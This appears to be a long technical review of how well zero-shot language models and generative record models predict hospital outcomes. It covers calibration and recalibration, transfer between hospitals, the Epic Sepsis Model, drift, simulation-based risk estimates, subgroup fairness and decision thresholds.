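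A move to a new hospital usually involves all three kinds of shift. Label shift can be corrected exactly, and it does not change AUROC, because the distribution of scores stays the same among patients with the outcome and among those without it. The predicted probabilities do have to change, however. Findings that imply a 20% risk of death on a ward where 10% of patients die imply only about a 2% risk on a ward where 1% die.

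### MedJev predicts twelve times too many deaths

MedJev ranks patients well by risk of death in hospital, but it predicted an average risk of 31.2% when 2.6% of them died. Lee and colleagues report an ECE of 0.286, which equals the difference between those two figures. An underestimate in any bin would have made the ECE larger than that difference, so, to within rounding, MedJev overestimated the risk in every bin, and errors that all go in one direction are the easiest kind to correct.

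MedJev's ECE was also high for readmission (0.272), long stay (0.191) and admission at triage (0.147). On three sets of medical exam and case questions, it was only 0.028 to 0.063. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore poor evidence of good calibration on patients. An exam question includes all the options, and a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right without information about any hospital's death rate.

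A model can also rank patients poorly and still have a low ECE. Qwen3.5-2B had an AUROC of 0.711 on the same patients, much worse than MedJev's, but its ECE for death was 0.02. It had no labels either, so it probably happened to give most patients a low probability of death.

### Correcting for the base rate

The correction is simplest in terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. If π is the base rate, the share of all patients who die, Bayes' theorem gives:

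odds of death given the record = [P(record | death) / P(record | survival)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Under pure label shift, the records of patients who die look the same in both settings, and so do those of survivors. The first bracket is therefore the same in both, and only the base rate differs. Dividing the equation for the new setting by the equation for the old one gives:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

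For MedJev, suppose the base rate falls from 31.2% to 2.6%. The base-rate odds fall from 0.453 to 0.0267, so each patient's odds are multiplied by 0.059. A stated risk of 80% has odds of 4. Multiplying by 0.059 gives odds of 0.235, which is a risk of 0.235 / 1.235, or about 19%.

| Stated risk | 10% | 31.2% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected risk | 0.7% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 19% | 53% |

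The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.926.

This calculation uses MedJev's average prediction as the old base rate, but the formula requires the base rate built into the model. Nobody knows that rate, and a language model may not have a single consistent one. Even if it does, the model's average prediction at a new hospital will differ from that rate, because the average also depends on how ill the hospital's patients are.

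Suppose a model assumes that half of all patients die and uses a single warning sign, found in 80% of patients who die and 20% of survivors. It gives patients with the sign a risk of 80% and everyone else 20%. At a hospital where 2.6% of patients die, about 22% have the sign, so the average prediction is 33%. Adjusting the predictions to the hospital's death rate, starting from the 50% the model assumed, gives patients with the sign a risk of 9.6%, which is correct. Starting from the 33% average instead gives them 18%, almost twice the true risk. MedJev's corrected figure of 19% could be too high for the same reason.

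A hospital can detect this mistake if it knows its overall death rate. In the example, the predictions corrected from 33% still average 4.9%, but only 2.6% of patients die. The hospital can keep lowering the predicted odds until the average prediction matches the death rate. Under pure label shift, this gives the right prediction for every patient, and the hospital doesn't need to match individual predictions to outcomes.

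### Recalibration with local labels

If the shift isn't pure, multiplying all the odds by one number isn't enough. Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling, which has two parameters:

log(new odds) = a × log(stated odds) + b

With a = 1 this is the base-rate correction, and the factor of 0.059 corresponds to b = −2.83. Setting a below 1 narrows the differences between patients' log-odds, which helps if the model exaggerates them, and setting it above 1 widens them. The team fitted a and b to MIMIC-IV patients with known outcomes, without changing MedJev. The ECE for death fell from 0.286 to 0.007, compared with 0.014 for XGBoost. It fell to 0.027 for long stay and 0.024 for readmission.

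In the paper's abstract, the 0.007 figure appears in the same sentence as a proposal to use 50 to 200 labelled examples, but the paper's experiments with different numbers of labels don't support linking the two. With 50 labels, the ECE for death was about 0.03. With 200, it ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no tasks. Since 0.007 is below that range, it probably came from a larger sample, perhaps 1,000 labels, the most the team tried.

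Fifty labels are very few for a rare outcome. At the death rate in these data, a random sample of 50 contains one death on average, and about a third of such samples contain none.

An ECE of 0.03 is also easy to reach when only 2.6% of patients die. A program that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.026, and one that gave every patient 2.6% would have an ECE of zero, but neither would be useful to a doctor. It would be more useful to check whether about 30% of the patients with a recalibrated risk near 30% die. The sample that Lee and colleagues scored probably included fewer than a hundred deaths, so any such check on their data would be imprecise.

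After recalibration, MedJev's ranking of patients is still zero-shot, but its probabilities are not, because they depend on labelled patients from the hospital. Matching only the overall death rate stays closer to zero-shot, since it needs only the hospital's death rate and no labelled cases. A hospital with 1,000 labelled patients could also use them to train a conventional model, so the fair comparison is between recalibrated MedJev and a model trained on those labels. With that many labels, XGBoost ranked patients about as well as MedJev for death and better for admission from the emergency department.

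Recalibration can't improve a bad ranking. Llama-3.3-70B ranked patients for readmission hardly better than chance, and even the best recalibration of such a score would give nearly everyone the hospital's average risk. Recalibration also can't do much when written reasoning has pushed almost every patient's probability to the same extreme. A correction that is right on average can still overstate the risk for one group of patients and understate it for another.

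A correction is also specific to the outcome it was fitted for. When Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of exam questions and applied it to a benchmark of difficult case reports, the ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.112. A hospital that uses a model for five outcomes will probably need five corrections, each fitted on labels for that outcome.

### A trained model moves from Boston to Stanford

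Shin and Kim trained their model, GLoC-EHR, on tens of thousands of labelled admissions from MIMIC-IV, so it is not zero-shot. To test it on another hospital's records, they ran it on EHRSHOT without retraining. The table gives the results for the version that answers without writing out its reasoning.

| Outcome | AUROC in Boston | AUROC at Stanford | Prevalence in Boston | Prevalence at Stanford |
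| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 0.955 | 0.929 | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Long stay | 0.867 | 0.758 | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| Readmission | 0.798 | 0.640 | 6.9% | 23.7% |
| Average | 0.873 | 0.776 | | |

The average AUROC fell by about 0.1, with drops of 0.03 for death, 0.11 for long stay and 0.16 for readmission. We would expect this pattern if local arrangements matter most for when patients leave and whether they come back. Label shift, a change only in how common each outcome is, can't be the cause because it doesn't change AUROC. The patients, the way staff recorded them, or the link between record and outcome must have differed.

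Recording differed between hospitals. Stanford's data often split one hospital stay into several visits, and 60.9% of consecutive inpatient visits began within a day of the previous discharge. Shin and Kim merged 40,627 visits into 12,699 admissions. Without that step, the readmission rate would have been 39% instead of 23.7%, because many continuations of the same stay would have counted as readmissions. They also had to drop events whose codes were not in the model's training data. On readmission at Stanford, a comparison model scored 0.631 when it learned codes with their written descriptions and 0.557 when it learned them only as arbitrary labels. This is some support for using text to transfer a model between hospitals, which is also part of the case for language models.

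Label shift also can't explain the forecasts in the previous section, where the version of GLoC-EHR that reasons in writing predicted an average 57% risk of a long stay at Stanford, although only 31% of stays were long. If the model had been well calibrated in Boston, where 37% of stays were long, label shift alone would have brought its average prediction slightly below 37%. Either the model already overstated the risk in Boston, or something about Stanford's records made patients look more likely to stay long than they were. Shin and Kim plan to recalibrate for each new group of patients.

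A prompted model isn't fitted to one hospital's records, so it has no local advantage to lose when it is used at another. On EHRSHOT, GPT5-Mini scored 0.742 on long stay and 0.609 on readmission without any labels, not far below the transferred GLoC-EHR's 0.758 and 0.640. The comparison is rough because Shin and Kim selected and merged visits by their own rules. Still, it suggests that much of a trained model's lead comes from training on data from the same hospital where it is tested. A hospital with no labels has to choose between a zero-shot model and one trained elsewhere, which may perform about equally well.

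### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of a score that didn't hold up elsewhere predates these language models. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, a form of logistic regression fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

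Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). About 7% of them involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

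The gap came partly from the change of hospital and partly from how the study measured performance. The 0.63 figure uses the highest score each patient reached before sepsis began. When the team tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a reasonable point about installation, but it also means that the published scores described a tuned system, so a hospital that skipped the tuning had no reason to expect the same results.

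Later studies found similar problems. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested the model at nine hospitals in one network, and its AUROC ranged from about 0.55 to 0.73. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested it again at Michigan, on 77,582 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was close to chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from flagging sepsis that doctors already suspected.

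Epic released a revised version in 2022 and, according to the health news outlet STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The scores above are for the original version, so they aren't evidence against the new one. But Epic's solution was local training, which zero-shot models are supposed to make unnecessary.

### Drift over time

A model can also fail in the hospital where it was built, as medicine changes. Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tested each on the following nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). All seven ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the start, but all came to overpredict the risk of kidney injury. This error grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the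 random forest and the neural network.

Davis and colleagues linked the overprediction to changes in how often kidney injury occurred, which is consistent with label shift. Concept shift, meaning changes in how strongly each input predicted the outcome, helped explain why some models drifted more than others. Monitoring only AUROC would have missed both problems.

Conditions can also change suddenly. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had caused a surge of false alerts (Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but now it was often caused by COVID-19.

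The zero-shot results on MIMIC-IV provide almost no evidence about drift. Shin and Kim divided the data by patient, not by date, as did Lee and colleagues, so their conventional baselines could be trained on patients from 2018 and tested on patients from 2010. The language models were released years after the last of these admissions, so their training data probably describes treatments that were not yet available to these patients. Testing on admissions from after the model's release, suggested earlier as a safeguard against contamination, would also reveal drift.

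### When the supplier replaces the model

A hospital that runs a logistic regression can keep the same coefficients for ten years. If it instead sends prompts to a company's hosted language model, its predictions for the same patients and records may change suddenly, even if its own software stays the same, because the supplier can update a model without changing its name or retire a version.

A model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Critics of an earlier draft, which had tested only primes, pointed out that the model had mainly switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime". This is a fair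 defence of the model's mathematical ability, but such a switch would still be a problem for clinical prediction. A calibration correction has to cancel a model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no", so a correction fitted to the old tendency would be wrong for the new one.

In Lee and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-9B ranks patients by risk of death nearly as well as MedJev, but its ECE is 0.426, compared with 0.286. If Qwen3.5-9B, like MedJev, overestimates risk in every bin, its average prediction is about 45%. The correction that turns MedJev's 31.2% into 2.6% would turn 45% into 4.6%. A supplier who replaced MedJev with Qwen3.5-9B and kept the same correction could report almost the same AUROC, while the number of patients above a hospital's alarm threshold rose sharply.

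Hospitals can reduce this risk by running an open-weight model on their own computers, or by paying for a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it. Either way, they can keep a set of records from recent local patients with known outcomes and repeat the test on it before every change of model, prompt or record format. The set must be large enough to detect a change in calibration, so a hospital still needs labelled records after installing a zero-shot model.

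### Predictions from simulated patients

Some generative record models forecast an outcome by simulating many possible futures for a patient and counting how often the outcome occurs. For example, ETHOS, which Pawel Renc and colleagues introduced in 2024, was trained on MIMIC-IV and represents a patient's history as a sequence of tokens for diagnoses, drugs, lab results and time intervals. It generates a possible future from a real history by repeatedly sampling the next token and adding it to the sequence.

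In *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah argue that such models are simulators and that their output should not be called prediction. If 60 of 100 simulated timelines include a readmission, the model reports a 60% risk, but the rate among real patients may differ. Doctors who treat the reported figure as a patient's actual risk could overtreat some patients and miss others.

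The word "simulator" is hardly controversial, since ETHOS stands for Enhanced Transformer for Health Outcome Simulation. Nor does it settle whether the numbers are any good. Weather forecasters also run many simulations and count how often it rains, and their probabilities are useful because forecasters check them against real weather. The argument is really about how much checking these models have had. Bedi, Fries and Shah propose that developers report five things:

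- how well the model predicts rare events as well as common ones
- whether a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to 30% of patients having the outcome
- how often the model fails to generate a complete timeline
- whether it relies on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of medical conditions
- how well it does on a substantially different patient population without retraining

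All except timeline completion apply equally to a prompted language model.

The ETHOS team reported in 2025, before the commentary, that calibration curves supported the reliability of its model's risk estimates. But the team tested the estimates on MIMIC-IV, which also supplied the training data, so the result doesn't show whether they would be reliable in a different population. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports that another simulator's seven-day risk estimates closely matched observed frequencies for eight events, including discharge, death and blood transfusion.

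Longer simulations may be less reliable because each generated event becomes part of the history for the next. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) compared the mix of simulated events with the real mix over 14 days, using total variation, the share of events that would have to change for the two mixes to match. Even after recalibration, total variation rose by about 0.04 with each doubling of the number of generated events, or by about 0.30 over the eight doublings from 1 event to 256. A model could get the overall mix wrong and still predict one outcome well, but the growing error is a reason to check calibration separately at one week and at two years.

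*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), a report from Epic with Shah as a co-author, is the closest thing to a developer's response. It describes a model trained on Cosmos, Epic's collection of de-identified records from more than 300 million patients. The model succeeds the smaller models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025). Without task-specific training, it reached an AUROC of 0.799 for readmission within 30 days, compared with 0.719 for a supervised baseline. The report calls for prospective studies and further checks of local calibration, patient subgroups, event frequencies, timeline completion and new settings. This list covers all of the five criteria except the audit of shortcuts.

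The model's design addresses some shortcuts. Lab results enter a timeline when they become available, not when a nurse draws the blood. The new model also predicts length of stay without the encounter's main diagnosis, which the previous model received. Its average error for adults was still slightly lower, at 2.77 days compared with 2.85 for the previous model.

Discarding incomplete timelines can bias a risk estimate upwards. To predict death within a year of an outpatient visit, Nagarathnam and colleagues generate 60 timelines per patient. They keep a timeline if it contains a death or reaches the full year, extend the others up to four times, and discard any that are still too short. Suppose 6 of a patient's 60 timelines contain a death, which gives a risk of 10%, and 18 of the other 54 run out of tokens before the year ends. Discarding those 18 leaves 6 deaths in 42 timelines, or 14%.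 Patients with frequent tests and treatments use up tokens fastest, so the bias would probably be largest for the sickest patients. Extending the short timelines reduces the bias, but judging how much remains requires the completion rate.

Counting is also imprecise. With 60 futures and a true simulated risk of 10%, the estimate for one patient can easily fall anywhere between 2% and 18%. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses the probability the model assigns to death at each step of a simulation. With ETHOS, this method needed about 10 futures per patient to match the AUROC that simple counting achieved with 100. It requires less computation and gives less variable estimates, but if the model's simulated patients die too often, the estimated risk will still be too high.

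Rare events are harder to simulate. Epic's model has no token for a procedure that occurs fewer than 10,000 times in the dataset, so it can't include such a procedure in any future it simulates.

Epic's tests also don't show whether the scores would hold in later years. The predictions of death start from encounters in 2022 and 2023, but the training data run to April 2025. Even if none of the test patients were in the training data, the model was trained on other patients treated in the same years and afterwards. It won't have that advantage when a hospital uses it in 2027, because its training data end before then.

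## Do the models work equally well for all patient groups?

Even a recalibrated model can be wrong for particular groups of patients, and a model with a good overall AUROC can still rank patients in one group badly. There is little evidence on how zero-shot models perform across groups. In studies that compared them with conventional models, they often looked fairer, but sometimes only because they predicted poorly for everyone. The clearest difference in performance is between age groups. For most other groups, the test sets are too small to detect any but very large differences.

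### Three measures that can disagree

AUROC by group measures how well the model ranks patients within each group, but not whether its scores for a whole group are too low. A model is calibrated within groups if its predicted risks match the observed rates in each group. Error rates are equal if, at a given alarm threshold, the model misses the same share of true cases in each group and raises false alarms for the same share of non-cases.

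Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10%, and staff act on the 60% scores. The model is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100 patients, A and B, but the outcome is more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored 60% | 40 patients, 24 with the outcome | 20 patients, 12 with the outcome |
| Scored 10% | 60 patients, 6 with the outcome | 80 patients, 8 with the outcome |
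| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
| Missed cases | 6 of 30 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| False alarms | 16 of 70 (23%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A patient in group B who will have the outcome is twice as likely to be missed, even though a score of 60% means the same thing in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this, derived for scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With p as the base rate:

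false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Precision is 60% in both groups. If group B also had a miss rate of 20%, the equation would give it a false alarm rate of 13%, compared with 23% in group A. When precision is equal but base rates differ, the miss rate, the false alarm rate or both must differ between the groups, unless the model raises no false alarms.

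Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. The example fails the second condition, because patients with the outcome have an average score of 0.50 in group A and 0.40 in group B. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately meet all three only if at least one of those cases approximately holds.

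A hospital could lower the threshold for group B by also acting on a random half of its 10% scores. It would then miss only 20% of cases there, as in group A, but it would flag 40 more patients to find 4 more cases, and the false alarm rate would rise to 55%. Whether that is worth it depends on what an alarm leads to. In a hospital, a high score usually brings extra attention, so missed cases often matter more than false alarms, which do the most obvious harm in court, where a high score can bring a harsher penalty.

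The theorem doesn't account for every gap. Kabir and Haque (2026), in *Can Zero-Shot LLMs Predict Child Malnutrition?*, gave GPT-4o-mini survey data, not hospital records, on 17,106 young children in Bangladesh and asked it whether each child was stunted (very short for their age). The AUROC was almost the same for the poorest households (0.581) and the richest (0.583). But the model labelled every child in the poorest group as stunted, when 45% were, and missed 75% of the stunted children in the richest group. These errors come from bad calibration as well as different base rates, and comparing AUROCs would not have revealed them.

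### When the label itself is unfair

All of these measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a case where it wasn't, involving widely used commercial software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Among patients with the same software score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

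The software predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised that share to 46.5%. Yet the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out.

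Readmission has a similar problem, because a patient has to reach a hospital to be readmitted. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* notes that acute hospitalization in general often depends on access to care, and therefore on race and income. Suppose that in each of two groups, 20 of 100 discharged patients become ill enough to need hospital care within 30 days. In the first group, 18 return to the same hospital, but in the second only 12 do, because the others go elsewhere, have no transport or fear the bill.

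A model that predicted the label perfectly would flag 18 patients in the first group and 12 in the second, and would pass every fairness test based on errors. A model that flagged exactly the 20 patients in each group who needed care would do worse, because it would appear to raise false alarms for 2 of 82 patients (2%) in the first group and 8 of 88 (9%) in the second. The model that overlooks people with poor access to care would therefore score better in an audit based on the label.

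Length of stay can make patients seem more or less sick than they are. A slow insurer can keep someone in hospital who is no sicker than other patients, while someone who is losing wages may leave before it is safe. This matters little for planning beds, but if hospitals use the predictions to direct extra care, they could favour patients who need it less.

A zero-shot model can't learn this bias from the hospital's labels, but it is still scored against them.

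### Why a poor model can look fair

In the journal version of ClinicRealm, Zhu and colleagues compared each model's results across age, gender and race groups. Their two main measures were disparate impact, which compares how often a model flags patients in each group, and equal opportunity, which compares how often it catches the true cases in each group. Zero-shot language models generally came closer to equality than many conventional models, but no model was fair on every measure. Conventional models trained on all the data sometimes amplified biases, particularly for age and gender. Fine-tuning a language model occasionally widened the gaps between groups, while better prompts often narrowed them.

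This is mildly encouraging, but disparate impact is a doubtful measure of fairness when the model is predicting death. Older patients die more often, so an accurate model should flag them more often, and one that flags all ages equally is probably missing real differences in risk. The MIMIC-IV test set also has only 200 patients, 17 of whom died. If eight of those who died were women, correctly flagging one more of them would raise the model's detection rate for women by 12.5 percentage points.

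Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) found an even larger fairness advantage in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict discharge within 24 hours at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and transfer to intensive care within 24 hours in MIMIC-IV. For each task, they compared two groups each by race, sex and age, using one measure based on error rates and one based on how often the model gave a positive prediction. Zero-shot GPT-4 was fairer than gradient-boosted trees trained on local data in all 12 comparisons.

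But GPT-4's AUROC was only 0.629 at Vanderbilt and 0.602 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.847 and 0.894 for the tree-based models. A coin toss would score perfectly on both fairness measures, because it flags half of every group whether or not they have the outcome. Brown and colleagues doubt that fairness can justify using a model that predicts this badly. Their significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat 30 resampled copies of the same predictions as 30 independent observations. With enough copies, almost any difference would become significant.

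These were older models, and stronger ones may keep some of the advantage because they still don't learn a hospital's past practices from its labels. To show this, a study would have to compare models with similar accuracy, or report the missed cases in each group instead of only the gap between groups.

### Scores fall with age

The most detailed subgroup results come from EarlyDx, the benchmark for naming diagnoses at admission. Li and colleagues report F1 scores for one model they fine-tuned and three zero-shot models.

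| Age | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | Nemotron-550B | GLM-5.2 | OpenBioLLM-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–40 | 0.802 | 0.492 | 0.476 | 0.246 |
| 41–60 | 0.785 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.176 |
| 61–75 | 0.741 | 0.355 | 0.314 | 0.154 |
| 76 and over | 0.718 | 0.346 | 0.295 | 0.157 |

The zero-shot models scored 30% to 38% lower for the oldest group than for the youngest, and the fine-tuned model scored about 10% lower. All four systems also scored lower for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, than for privately insured patients, but Medicare patients and older patients are largely the same people.

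Li and colleagues suggest that older patients are harder for the models because they have more illnesses and more recorded diagnoses, 1.72 per visit compared with 1.42 for the youngest. The number of diagnoses can't fully explain why the zero-shot models do worse on older patients. If a model lists four diagnoses and finds the same share of the true ones, its F1 rises when the patient has more true diagnoses, because fewer of its guesses are wrong. More likely, the illnesses are harder to tell apart in an older patient's record.

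Scores were roughly similar across race, sex and language groups. The benchmark also checks whether the early record supports each diagnosis. The share of supported diagnoses varied by at most 5 percentage points between groups, so this check didn't obviously favour any of them. But the Asian, Hispanic and non-English-speaking groups each had fewer than 150 scored visits, so Nemotron's lower score for Hispanic patients (0.316) than for White patients (0.385) could be noise or a real problem.

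The subgroup scores also come from only part of the test set. The fine-tuned model scored about 0.76 on these visits but 0.51 in the main results, so the table is better evidence of how performance differs by age than of how well the models perform overall.

### How few cases are left

Splitting a test set by patient group leaves almost too few positive labels to compare groups on the rarest outcomes. EHRSHOT's test split has 21 positive labels for celiac disease. A group that makes up 10% of the patients would have about two of them, and a group that makes up 5% would have one on average, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

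The Hanley–McNeil formula used earlier gives the uncertainty in a difference between two groups. The variances of the two AUROCs add up, so the standard error of the difference is:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The table applies this to celiac disease, assuming an AUROC of 0.671 in both groups, and to death in Shin and Kim's MIMIC-IV test set, assuming 0.827. The last column shows the smallest observed gap that would be statistically distinguishable from zero.

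| Outcome | Split | Positive cases | Smallest detectable gap in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celiac disease | Two equal halves | 10 and 11 | 0.26 |
| Celiac disease | 10% and 90% | 2 and 19 | 0.44 |
| Death in hospital | Two equal halves | 107 and 107 | 0.07 |
| Death in hospital | 10% and 90% | 21 and 193 | 0.12 |

The formula isn't reliable with only two positive cases, but no other method could get a useful answer from so few. For celiac disease, a true gap of 0.20 would be enough to make a model useful for men and nearly worthless for women, yet even with groups of equal size, it would go undetected about two-thirds of the time.

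A paper may therefore report "no significant difference" between groups only because it had too few patients to detect one. To support a claim of equal performance, researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. For celiac disease on EHRSHOT, an observed gap of zero would still be compatible with a true gap of up to 0.26 in either direction.

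Combining data from several hospitals would help most because it would add positive cases. Combining different outcomes would also add cases, but the average could hide that a model is worse for women on one disease and worse for men on another.

### Changing only who the patient is

Researchers can avoid the shortage of cases by taking one written case, changing only the patient's stated race, income or other characteristic, and seeing whether the model's answer changes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the largest such study discussed here, by Omar and colleagues. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions with the same clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs.

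The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when a patient was labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having a high income. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences, which appeared in all nine models.

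*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese language models, found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, but their size and nature depended on the model and the task. Qwen, for example, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women.

These experiments can show that the patient's stated group caused the change in the model's output, because everything else stayed the same. They don't need recorded outcomes, so biased outcome labels can't distort the results. Every case appears in every version, so a small minority group has as many test cases as the majority.

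They can't show how often the model is wrong about real patients. Real groups also differ in how often doctors test them, how long their records are and which diseases they have. A model could ignore race and still miss more Black patients because their records contain less information. Some changes in the answer are correct, since a model should give different risks of death at 40 and at 80.

Removing the label from the prompt doesn't remove other information associated with it, either. When Kabir and Haque left out household wealth, GPT-4o-mini still labelled almost all of the poorest children as stunted, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 6%. The parents' education, the type of toilet and the place of birth could have indicated poverty.

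Omar and colleagues tested recommendations, so their experiments don't show that the same models would give biased probabilities of a long stay or readmission. Researchers could test those predictions with the same method by running a benchmark's existing prompts twice, changing only the recorded race or sex, and reporting how many patients cross the alarm threshold.

### People and measurements missing from the records

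A dataset from one hospital can only test a model on the people who reach that hospital. Li and colleagues note that the mix of races and languages in EarlyDx reflects the area the Boston hospital serves and doesn't represent the United States. People who avoid hospitals because of cost or distance are missing from the data, so subgroup analysis can't show how well the model works for them.

De-identification also hides the exact ages of patients over 89 in MIMIC-IV, so researchers can't tell whether the models' performance keeps declining with patient age from 90 to 100.

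A measurement can also be less accurate for one group. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The invented patient in the first section had a reading of 90%. If she were Black, her true oxygen level would be more likely to be dangerously lower, and a model could not detect this from the reading. If doctors relied on the same reading, the error could also affect her treatment.

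### Should the prompt include race?

Medical calculators for kidney function, lung function and risks in childbirth have long included adjustments for race. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that many of these systematically disadvantaged Black patients. Several specialties are now re-examining them.

The case for including race is that it may carry information the rest of the record lacks, such as the likely error in an oxygen reading or the effects of poor access to care, so a score that leaves it out could be too low for one group and too high for another. The case against is that race is a social category and a poor substitute for whatever causes the risk. Including it can also turn past inequality into a reason to give someone less care.

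The effect of including race as an input depends largely on the label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. In the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a model trained on costs with race as an input could learn that a Black patient costs less than a White patient with the same record. It would then give the Black patient a lower score, which would predict costs more accurately but reflect the patient's need less well. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses that case to examine how the choice of inputs affects who gets help. If the label measured illness well, including race could instead improve calibration.

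Prompted models bring an extra risk because their output may reflect assumptions about race that are not in the prompt. *Same child, different risk* cites work by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial language models repeated debunked claims about racial differences.

Leaving out demographics appears to reduce accuracy little, if at all. When Brown and colleagues removed all demographic information, the trees' AUROC stayed at 0.894 on MIMIC-IV and went from 0.847 to 0.846 at Vanderbilt. Zero-shot GPT-4 went from 0.602 to 0.601 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.629 to 0.649 at Vanderbilt. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that other inputs may have acted as proxies for demographics, and a loss of calibration within groups wouldn't show up in AUROC.

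Leaving race out of a zero-shot model's prompt is the reasonable default unless a test on local patients shows that including it improves calibration within groups. The hospital should still keep race in its test data so that it can check whether the model misses more patients in one group than in another.

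## Would acting on the predictions help patients?

To use a model's scores in patient care, a hospital needs a threshold above which staff act, an action they can take, and an estimate of how much that action changes the outcome. AUROC includes none of these, so it is the same whether staff act on the top 1% of scores or the top half, and whether the action saves lives or does nothing. *Making machine learning matter to clinicians* (Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring a model's actionability before its calibration or net benefit. That order makes sense because better probabilities don't help a ward that would treat every patient the same way.

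### Where a threshold comes from

Acting on a patient who would otherwise have the outcome brings some benefit, B. Acting on a patient who wouldn't have had it does some harm, H, such as a side effect or an hour of a nurse's time. If the patient's risk is p, the expected gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when p is above:

p* = H / (H + B)

In 1980, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a risk threshold for acting that depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Staff should act on any risk above 10% if a missed case is nine times as bad, and above 20% if it is four times as bad.

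The more effective an action is, the lower the risk threshold for taking it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Its benefit and harm are equal for patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, they would be equal at a 5% risk. A benchmark that records only who had a heart attack can't show what share of heart attacks the drug prevents or how often it causes the side effect.

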